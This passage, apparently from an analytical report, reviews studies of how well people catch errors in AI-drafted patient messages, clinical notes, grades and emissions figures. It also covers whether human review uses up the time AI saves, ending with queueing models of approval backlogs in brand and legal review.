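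A long list of incidents doesn't show how common errors are unless we also know how many documents were filed. Mukunda mentions a database of court filings with AI errors that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Those 1,333 would be 0.13% of the total if lawyers and litigants had filed a million AI-assisted documents, but 2.7% if they had filed 50,000. The growth could mean that people check less carefully, that more of them use AI, or that more opponents and judges look for invented cases.

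Reported incidents also misrepresent which faults get through. People outside the company found the errors in all these cases, and most had a reason to look. A scholar knew the literature, opposing lawyers wanted to win, and GPTZero sells AI detection. They mostly found invented sources, which anyone can prove false with a search. An exaggerated saving on a heating bill is harder to disprove and may annoy each customer only slightly. A missing safety warning could go unreported until someone is hurt, and even then newspapers might not connect it with AI.

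## How many errors do reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

Researchers can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by running studies with known errors, but not from reported incidents. The studies' results vary widely. In one experiment, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty messages an AI had drafted for them. In an older study, professional transcriptionists removed about nine tenths of the serious errors in computer-typed clinical notes. None of these people were reviewing brand or legal content, nor were the teachers, laboratory volunteers and paid online participants in the other experiments.

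### Messages to patients and dictated notes

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues comes closest to what a company does when it checks messages to customers. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from patients. Each came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians caught about a third of these, and only one physician corrected all four.

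According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, so the two missing warnings were about as hard to catch as the typo and the outdated advice.

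For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it without any edits. At least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A company that logs its reviewers' changes therefore can't assume that an edited draft was fully checked, since the reviewer may have changed the greeting without checking the advice. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

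The sample is small, so if 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. The patients were also fictitious, and physicians may read more carefully when a real child is ill.

The figure for clinical notes is more encouraging. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Its source, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software typed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. This process is rather different from a doctor approving an AI draft.

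| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| **From the software** | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| **After the transcriptionist** | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| **Signed by the physician** | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, and most of the improvement came before the physician saw the note. By these counts the transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of the rest. (Both are net figures, since an editor can also introduce errors.)

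The transcriptionists were in a much better position to catch errors than a marketer with a polished draft and no source. Correcting text was their job, and they could compare it with the recording. They also had reason to expect dozens of errors, since the software made about 38 per note. Some were absurd, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where a physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5" days.

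When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to spot without medical training, so some physicians had probably signed without reading the notes.

Even people who are looking for errors overlook some. Two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, checked 33 notes for errors against accurate transcripts. Each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the errors only one of them found were minor.

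### Errors that require knowledge

The right document helps reviewers only if they understand it. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the US, recruited through the research platform Prolific, to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

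Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, such as the right type of emissions for the wrong year. They could recognise other errors only by applying the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen, which covered points such as whether a figure includes the whole company. They caught just 31% of these. Each type of error appeared in different tables, so differences between the tables may explain some of the gap.

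More effort would probably not have closed this gap. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not, and total time barely correlated with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics, slower participants did catch more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

A fifth of people missed a misspelt number in this simple task, perhaps because they were concentrating on finding the right row. The Latham & Watkins lawyers who overlooked a wrong title may also have been concentrating on something else.

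### Would people have been wrong without AI?

A reviewer who misses an AI's mistake might have made the same mistake alone. Testing this requires a comparison group that works without AI. Neither Biro and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues had one, but Shaw and Nave (2026) did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a heater and its stand cost $110 together, and the heater costs $100 more than the stand. Many people say the stand costs $10, but it costs $5.

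Some participants could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation, and it stated the wrong answers confidently. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

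People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. That figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. More than half of the answers from the group without it were wrong too, so many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, and those who asked for help may have been the ones who were stuck. A more reliable comparison, between the randomly assigned groups, shows that a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If it affected only the people who asked, the effect on them was about 27 points.

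The chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% without access, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. A reviewer's feeling that she checked a draft properly is therefore weak evidence that she did, though in the third experiment people were right somewhat more often on the puzzles they felt sure about.

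Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator. Their experiments measured participants' answers, not their reasoning, so someone who worked through the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer as the chatbot counts as following it. Participants also chose to ask for an answer, whereas a reviewer receives a draft without asking and is explicitly asked to find fault with it.

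### Saved effort, time and pay

People may accept wrong outputs because accepting is easier than objecting. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

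These results seem to conflict, but people who reject fewer figures also reject fewer sound ones. The researchers measured accuracy on seven figures, of which four were wrong and three were right. The error rates in this table are invented, but they reproduce the pattern:

| | Only mark as wrong | Type the correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Undercorrection** (4 wrong figures) | 35%, or 1.40 mistakes | 39%, or 1.56 mistakes |
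| **Overcorrection** (3 right figures) | 33%, or 0.99 mistakes | 23%, or 0.69 mistakes |
| **Mistakes per person** | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| **Accuracy** | 66% | 68% |

People who had to type missed 0.16 more errors on average but made 0.30 fewer mistakes of the other kind, so their accuracy rose. This difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, but the fall in corrections remained. Typing therefore seems to have changed which kind of mistakes people made, with little effect on how many.

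Some of the drop in overcorrection may have been useful, because a participant who has to supply the right figure will sometimes look for it and find that the AI was right. But this can't explain why people accepted more wrong figures. The more natural explanation is that they were saving effort.

This matters to a company even if accuracy stays the same, because holding back a sound heater advertisement delays it by a day, while publishing one without the bathroom warning could lead to an injury. Objecting also takes more effort in a company than in the experiment. A lawyer can approve a claim with a click, but if she rejects it she has to write down her reasons, read the next version and perhaps argue with the marketer.

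Lack of time, a related explanation, lowered accuracy in Shaw and Nave's second experiment but didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice. The experiment had 485 participants, some of whom were given only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without. They already followed wrong advice so often without the limit that there was little room for an increase.

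Paying people for accuracy had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' study. They offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, who may have thought it too small or too hard to win. Or participants may already have been trying their best. They caught 31% of definition errors, which suggests they lacked knowledge of emissions accounting that a bonus couldn't give them.

Shaw and Nave got a different result in their third experiment, with 450 people. They paid participants $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, while the share of right ones they rejected fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they were not simply rejecting more answers. They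 still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Everyone who received the payment also received the feedback, so it is unclear which one helped. Beck and colleagues' result makes feedback the more likely cause, but the two studies used different tasks and bonuses. Advertising reviewers rarely get such feedback. A brand reviewer who approves a faulty product picture may never find out, or may hear about it from customer service months later.

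### Trust in the source

Automation bias is often described as too much trust in automation. Researchers can test this by showing people the same faulty work and changing only who supposedly produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right.

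The suggested mark was always wrong. For some teachers it was too harsh, because four answers were right and the fair mark was 8. For the others it was too lenient, because only one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

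The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out that the label had as large an effect there as it did for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that harsh and lenient marks differed significantly when they analysed the two together.

An effect of 0.3 points is also small compared with the original error. In the harsh case, a teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. Teachers corrected only about half of that error, even when it came from a colleague and they could count the right answers. Seeing any suggested mark may have mattered more than who suggested it, but the experiment had no comparison group without a suggestion.

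Approving a faulty advertisement resembles accepting a lenient mark, because the AI has presented poor work as better than it is. The AI label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. The finding on harsh marks applies more naturally to an automated pre-check that wrongly flags a good draft. A marketer might accept the software's objection even though she would have argued with a colleague who raised the same one.

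It is unclear why the teachers deferred to harsh AI marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as capable and responsible. But the teachers rated these qualities only after they had given their marks, and may have been justifying those marks. The paper is also inconsistent about how capable teachers thought the AI was. It reports that they rated the AI as less capable than a colleague in both cases, but elsewhere that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence.

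Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about their general attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Of the 1,230 who later checked the figures, those who were sceptical of AI let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

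These are correlations, so making someone more sceptical of AI may not make them a better checker. Sceptical people may also be more careful or better with numbers. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test resisted wrong answers more often, but this link did not reappear in their second experiment.

An AI's early mistakes may not make people trust it less. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven. They kept this conclusion when they published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026. But nobody told participants when the first three figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious. A company's reviewers are often in the same position.

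The keenest users of AI don't look like the best people to check it, but they will probably be the ones who volunteer if a marketing department asks for reviewers of AI drafts. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks only among teachers who were under 51, held a higher degree or were confident with technology. The differences between the groups are uncertain because some of the estimates overlap, but they point the same way as the surveys of attitudes.

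### Fluent wording, rare errors and shared responsibility

Three other common explanations are plausible, but none of these experiments tested them by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

Fluent wording may make an error harder to notice. O'Kane and colleagues argue that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft, and Shaw and Nave expect people to defer more readily to fluent, confident answers. Reviewers removed most errors from the garbled dictated notes but missed most of them in the smooth patient messages, which fits this idea. But the reviewers, their training, their sources and the errors also differed. A proper test would put the same false claim into a polished advertisement and a clumsy one, and compare how many reviewers stop each.

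Boredom is a likely problem when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They did not vary the number of faulty drafts, so this is only a possible explanation. In Beck and colleagues' study, some participants saw four wrong figures out of ten and others saw seven, and this made no meaningful difference. But the task had only ten screens, which is probably too short for anyone to lose concentration.

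If rare errors do make people less alert, the experiments overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work, because errors were common in the experiments. Four of the 18 patient messages were faulty, as were about half of the chatbot's answers and every mark that the Greek teachers saw. In the heater example, only 5% of the advertisements were faulty. Errors in AI-written clinical notes are also rare. O'Kane and colleagues cite a figure of 1.47% of sentences containing invented content, or about one in 68. By comparison, the 2016 dictation software made an error about every 14 words.

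Reviewers who share an item may each leave the checking to the other, but none of these experiments varied the number of reviewers or told some of them that a colleague would check the work later. The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study reviewed after the transcriptionist and may have relied on her. That can't explain why they left the question marks, because the marks were meant to show that she had not been able to finish. Lack of time seems more likely. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, teachers who considered the AI responsible for its grade were more inclined to leave a harsh grade in place, but this finding has the same weakness as the ratings of ability.

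Several of these explanations can apply at once. A lawyer at the supplement company has read 60 sound advertisements when she reaches one with a wrong claim. The sentence reads well, the brand reviewer has approved it, and objecting would mean an hour of correspondence. If she approves it, reviewing that case alone could not show which of these reasons was decisive.

### People who reject sound output

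Some people make the opposite mistake and distrust AI when it is right. A 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human forecaster. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, sceptics caught more errors partly by rejecting more figures, including more correct ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the faulty items than her colleague, but wrongly rejects 5 points more of the sound ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, where four out of seven figures were wrong, her accuracy would be 3.6 points higher than her colleague's. At the heater company, where 50 out of 1,000 advertisements are faulty, she would stop five more faulty ones and about 48 more sound ones, so her accuracy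 would be 4.3 points lower. The company might still prefer her for safety warnings, but for seasonal backgrounds she would create a lot of unnecessary rework.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants also made errors by not using good advice. They answered wrongly 29% of the time on puzzles for which the chatbot would have given the right answer. People who consulted the chatbot when it was right overrode it only 7.3% of the time, so most of these errors must have come from people who didn't ask. Not asking was reasonable, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

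Reviewers may reject correct output because they lack relevant knowledge, even when they trust the tool. In Beck and colleagues' task, one of the correct figures came from a BlackBerry table that reported some emissions under two accounting methods. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, probably because they didn't know the difference between the methods. Similarly, a brand reviewer who doesn't know that the dose on the bottle has changed could reject an advertisement that correctly states the new dose.

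### How far the results apply to brand and legal review

Shaw and Nave's percentages don't transfer to a marketing department, though their findings may be significant for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests. Each puzzle has one right answer, which a patient person can work out from the text. A reviewer deciding whether a trial supports the claim that capsules stop people waking at night needs documents outside the advertisement and has to consider how viewers will understand the words.

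The studies' participants also differ from company reviewers. Beck and colleagues' checkers were not experts in emissions, and a lawyer who handles supplement claims every week should do much better than 31% on errors in her own field. Even experts can miss most errors, as the practising physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did with messages of a kind they answer routinely. But those physicians reviewed a wide range of medical questions, whereas a company's lawyer may see the same ten types of claim all year and know where they tend to go wrong.

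Conditions at work could make reviewers better or worse at catching errors than participants in an experiment. A reviewer who approves a real campaign has more to lose than someone who earns a few pounds for an online task, and she can ask a colleague or send the draft back. But she also reviews for months instead of minutes, has other work waiting and knows that the marketer wants a quick answer. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show how a year of this work affects attention.

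The studies also used older AI systems. The notes came from 2016 software, and the chatbot used GPT-4o, an old model by December 2026. Newer models are less likely to produce garbled text, which was the easiest kind of error to catch in these studies. The remaining errors are more likely to be plausible, such as an advertisement that cites a real trial but claims something slightly different from what the trial measured.

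The patterns in these experiments are more likely than the numbers to carry over to brand and legal review, especially where a task resembles one of the experiments. Checking that the heater advertisement gives the wattage on the specification sheet is like looking up a figure in an emissions table, and a reviewer with the right sheet should catch most errors. Checking Karen's sleep claim against a trial is more like applying the definitions, because it takes some knowledge of the subject. Noticing the missing bathroom warning is closest to noticing the child's diabetic emergency, which only five of 20 physicians did.

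None of these studies covers matters of taste. Researchers could count the errors the physicians missed because everyone agreed afterwards that the drafts were wrong. When two brand reviewers disagree about a joke, the company has to decide whose judgement to treat as correct before it can calculate either reviewer's catch rate.

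## Does review use up the time that AI saves?

Review often uses up the time that AI saves on short messages. In most studies of doctors who answered patients using AI drafts, reading and correcting the drafts took about as much time as the drafts saved. AI can save more time on longer documents, because a report that takes a day to write may take an hour or two to read. These timings come from medicine, software and general office work, not from brand or legal review.

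Review time and approval time can move in opposite directions. Review time is the working time a reviewer spends on an item, and approval time is the calendar time from submission to sign-off. If a lawyer receives the heater advertisement on Monday morning, spends ten minutes reading it on Thursday afternoon and then signs it off, the review time is ten minutes and the approval time is just over three days. AI can reduce the work on each advertisement and still slow down approval, because the lawyer now has more advertisements to review.

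### When a draft saves labour

An AI draft saves labour if

reading time + (share of drafts that need repair × time per repair) < time to write from scratch.

Review can use up the time that AI saves when drafts take long to check and often need repair. Suppose a customer asks whether she can plug a heater into an extension lead, and a support agent could write the answer in 90 seconds. Reading an AI draft and checking it against the manual takes the agent 30 seconds, and 40% of drafts need a repair that takes a minute. Using a draft then takes 54 seconds on average (30 + 0.4 × 60), which saves 36 seconds. If the drafts are wordier and less accurate, so that reading and checking take 50 seconds and 70% need repair, the average rises to 92 seconds, slightly longer than writing the answer unaided.

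Twenty seconds of extra reading hardly matters for a long report, but failed drafts are expensive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models for OpenAI on tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. They considered a workflow in which an expert tries the model, reviews its output and does the task herself if the output isn't good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reworks their figures for GPT-5. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model produces in 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61% from scratch, a task takes

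4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of 11%. If failed drafts need only trivial repairs, the total is 113.5 minutes and the expert works 3.56 times as fast. The true figure lies somewhere in between. Even if every failed draft means starting again, the expert saves time as long as fewer than about 72% of drafts fail.

GPT-5 is an old model by December 2026, and newer ones presumably fail less often. But if a person still spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even a perfect model can save at most 73% of the expert's time. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to judge the work, and a reviewer who has to open every source in a consulting report may need longer.

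A better AI model may shorten review, but by less than one might expect. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but never reaches 100%. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a model that makes a tenth as many errors saves a careful reviewer only about 12 minutes per task, as long as errors remain common enough to be worth looking for.

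### Time saved by not checking

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers miss, so a reviewer who approves drafts without reading them appears to save the most time. Lijo therefore divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks that go out with errors. The result is the maximum number of minutes of later work that an undetected error can create before the tool stops saving time overall.

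He applies this to an experiment with management consultants. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting finished a task in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% of them got it right, compared with 84.5%. A company would save time overall only if it could find and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of work (the 11.5 minutes saved ÷ the 0.245 increase in the error rate). That is hard to imagine for a false claim in a national advertisement. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the model handled badly, so the 47-minute figure doesn't describe ordinary consulting work.

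Lijo also tested an AI model as the reviewer of another model's financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he gave the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that only 3% of the briefs were faulty, it looked up far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment did not test human reviewers, but a company that records only how long its reviewers take could easily mistake less thorough checking for efficiency.

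### Doctors' replies to patients

UC San Diego Health was among the first US health systems to build AI-drafted replies into its patient messaging. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 52 physicians there who volunteered to receive drafts and 70 colleagues who did not. The volunteers started at one of two times, chosen at random, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the drafts from other changes.

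Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased physicians' reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. Before they had drafts, physicians in the group that got them first typically spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying. For them, the changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying. The comparison includes replies for which the physician ignored the draft, so it measures the effect of having drafts available, whether or not they were used.

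*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used system logs to time 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024, and separated useful drafts from useless ones. Each figure is a separate median, in seconds, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Reading before the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
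|---|---|---|---|
| **From a blank page** | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| **From a draft, keeping 10% or more** | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| **From a draft, discarding nearly all** | 54 | 100 | 171 |

When a draft was useful, clinicians spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading, and their total time was not significantly different from writing a reply from scratch. They discarded nearly all of the text in 57% of the drafts they started from. If the medians are treated as averages, a reply that began with a draft took about 163 seconds, six more than one written from scratch. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the replies with and without drafts may have answered different kinds of messages.

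Unused drafts also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but says that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving.

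A few seconds spent on each unused draft can cancel the time saved by the others. Out of 100 drafts, about 19 save 24 seconds each, or roughly 466 seconds in total. If a professional glances at each of the other 81 for six seconds, that takes up all the time saved. A company that drafts a reply to every customer email, including those that only say "thanks", would have the same problem.

Other studies of patient messages had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 162 clinicians in which reading and writing times didn't change, although the clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found inconsistent time savings, though many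 clinicians felt less burdened. A draft may make the work feel easier because the doctor doesn't have to find the opening words. That has some value, but it makes people's own estimates of time saved unreliable. Lijo cites a study by the research group METR in which software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points.

### Dartmouth's estimate of editing

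Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, which reports on a study of 146,000 conversations, says that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them. However, the study estimated the amount of editing from differences between texts and did not observe or time any editing.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and evaluated AI drafts on three sets totalling 700 messages. A judge model compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. It counted anything missing from the draft as text the clinician would have to add, and anything not in the clinician's reply as text to delete. On one set, drafts from small models without special instructions contained 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts'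 text matched the clinicians' replies.

These figures probably overstate the editing. A physician with an acceptable draft wouldn't delete 93% of it just to recreate the reply she would have written herself. The amount of changed text is also a poor guide to how long review takes. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea, and the draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician asked instead whether she could be pregnant. That question takes seconds to type, but the physician first has to notice that the draft overlooked a possible pregnancy.

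Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that the benefit would be substantial only if physicians edited less than 30% of a draft. Both numbers are impressions, and the team plans to measure editing time later.

### Editing clinical notes

AI seems to save more time on medical consultation notes, although how much depends on what researchers count. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (Doss, Aryee and colleagues, 2026) timed one hand surgeon across 68 visits. Editing an AI note took 55 seconds, about a third less than the 81 seconds needed to write an ordinary note. But the surgeon already knew what the AI note should contain, having written the ordinary note straight after each visit and edited the AI version later in the day. A marketer reviewing a draft about an unfamiliar product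 doesn't have that advantage. Six of the AI notes also contained critical errors.

In simulations reviewed by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI note, about five times as long as the surgeon did. The notes and software differed, so no single editing time represents them all. O'Kane and colleagues add that few studies measure the burden of editing.

Some of the work that AI appears to save has only moved elsewhere. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested software that turns a consultation into a note. In simulated visits, documentation time fell by nearly 70%, from 329 to 100 seconds. Work after the conversation rose from 155 to 209 seconds, a borderline result, and the whole visit took 861 seconds instead of 923, a difference that could be chance. Without the software, physicians had done much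 of their typing while the patient was talking, so counting only documentation time would overstate the saving.

In larger groups of physicians in ordinary practice, AI scribes save a modest amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that they cut documentation time by 73 seconds per patient during the shift but added 9 seconds after it. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Time also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among physicians who didn't use the scribes, so the scribes may account for only about 12 of the 30 seconds that users saved.

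Some studies estimate time savings without measuring time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* calculated its savings from assumed typing and reading speeds. The typical AI note had 168 words, and doctors typically added 50 and deleted none, so most of their editing was filling in what the draft had left out. An assumed reading speed doesn't include the time it takes to notice such omissions.

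### When output grows faster than review

Even when AI saves time on each draft, reviewers can end up with more work if the company uses that time to produce more. The best measured case comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

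By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer had doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human review also became less detailed. The share of changes on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers probably didn't have time to read twice as much with the same care, though some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

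Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reversals miss many defects and are a weak measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. Reversals per developer increased by a factor of about 1.4, but more slowly than the number of changes. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

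The reversal figure is less reassuring for marketing content than for code. Developers can run automatic tests before anyone reads a change, and faulty code often fails visibly. A false heating claim in an advertisement can go unnoticed until somebody complains, and withdrawing the advertisement doesn't help customers who have already bought the heater. Developers can also review each other's work, which let the company enlarge its pool of reviewers. A marketing department can't do the same for legal review, because its copywriters aren't lawyers. However, most advertisements are much shorter than a code change, and approved templates and risk tiers can greatly reduce the number of variations reviewers have to check.

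Human review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, on both ordinary and AI-written changes.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's review work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adopting it, the projects' maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote or handled about 14% more comments on each. Contributors submitted more changes at first, perhaps because they expected quicker feedback. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid,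 so the AI's review gave them more to read.

### How a queue forms

Approval can become slow well before reviewers run out of capacity. Suppose the heater company's lawyer can review 10 items a day on average, and new items arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average approval time in working days is

1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per day).

| Arrivals per day | Share of the day the lawyer is busy | Average approval time |
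|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |

If AI lets the marketers submit nine items a day instead of five, output rises by 80% and approval takes five times as long. The lawyer still spends the same time on each item, but items wait longer for her because they arrive unevenly. She can't use a quiet hour to review items that nobody has submitted yet, and when six arrive together, she has little spare time to catch up. Even though she is still free for a tenth of the day, another half an item a day would double the average approval time.

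If more than 10 items arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing. At 12 a day, it grows by two items daily and reaches 40 after 20 working days, which is four days' work for the lawyer. In practice, the lawyer reads faster or managers bypass her. At the software company, He and colleagues saw work bypass review. Among changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Completion times across all changes recovered mainly because more changes skipped that kind of review.

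Poor drafts also enter the queue more than once. If each item needs an average of 1.5 rounds of review, the lawyer has nine reviews to do each day for six new items. Each round then takes a day on average, not counting the time the marketer needs for corrections.

The model assumes one reviewer who takes items in order, with review times that vary at random. Marketing departments tend to submit whole campaigns at once, which makes the waits longer. Reviewing urgent items first shortens their wait but delays the rest.

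### Approval times in drug promotion

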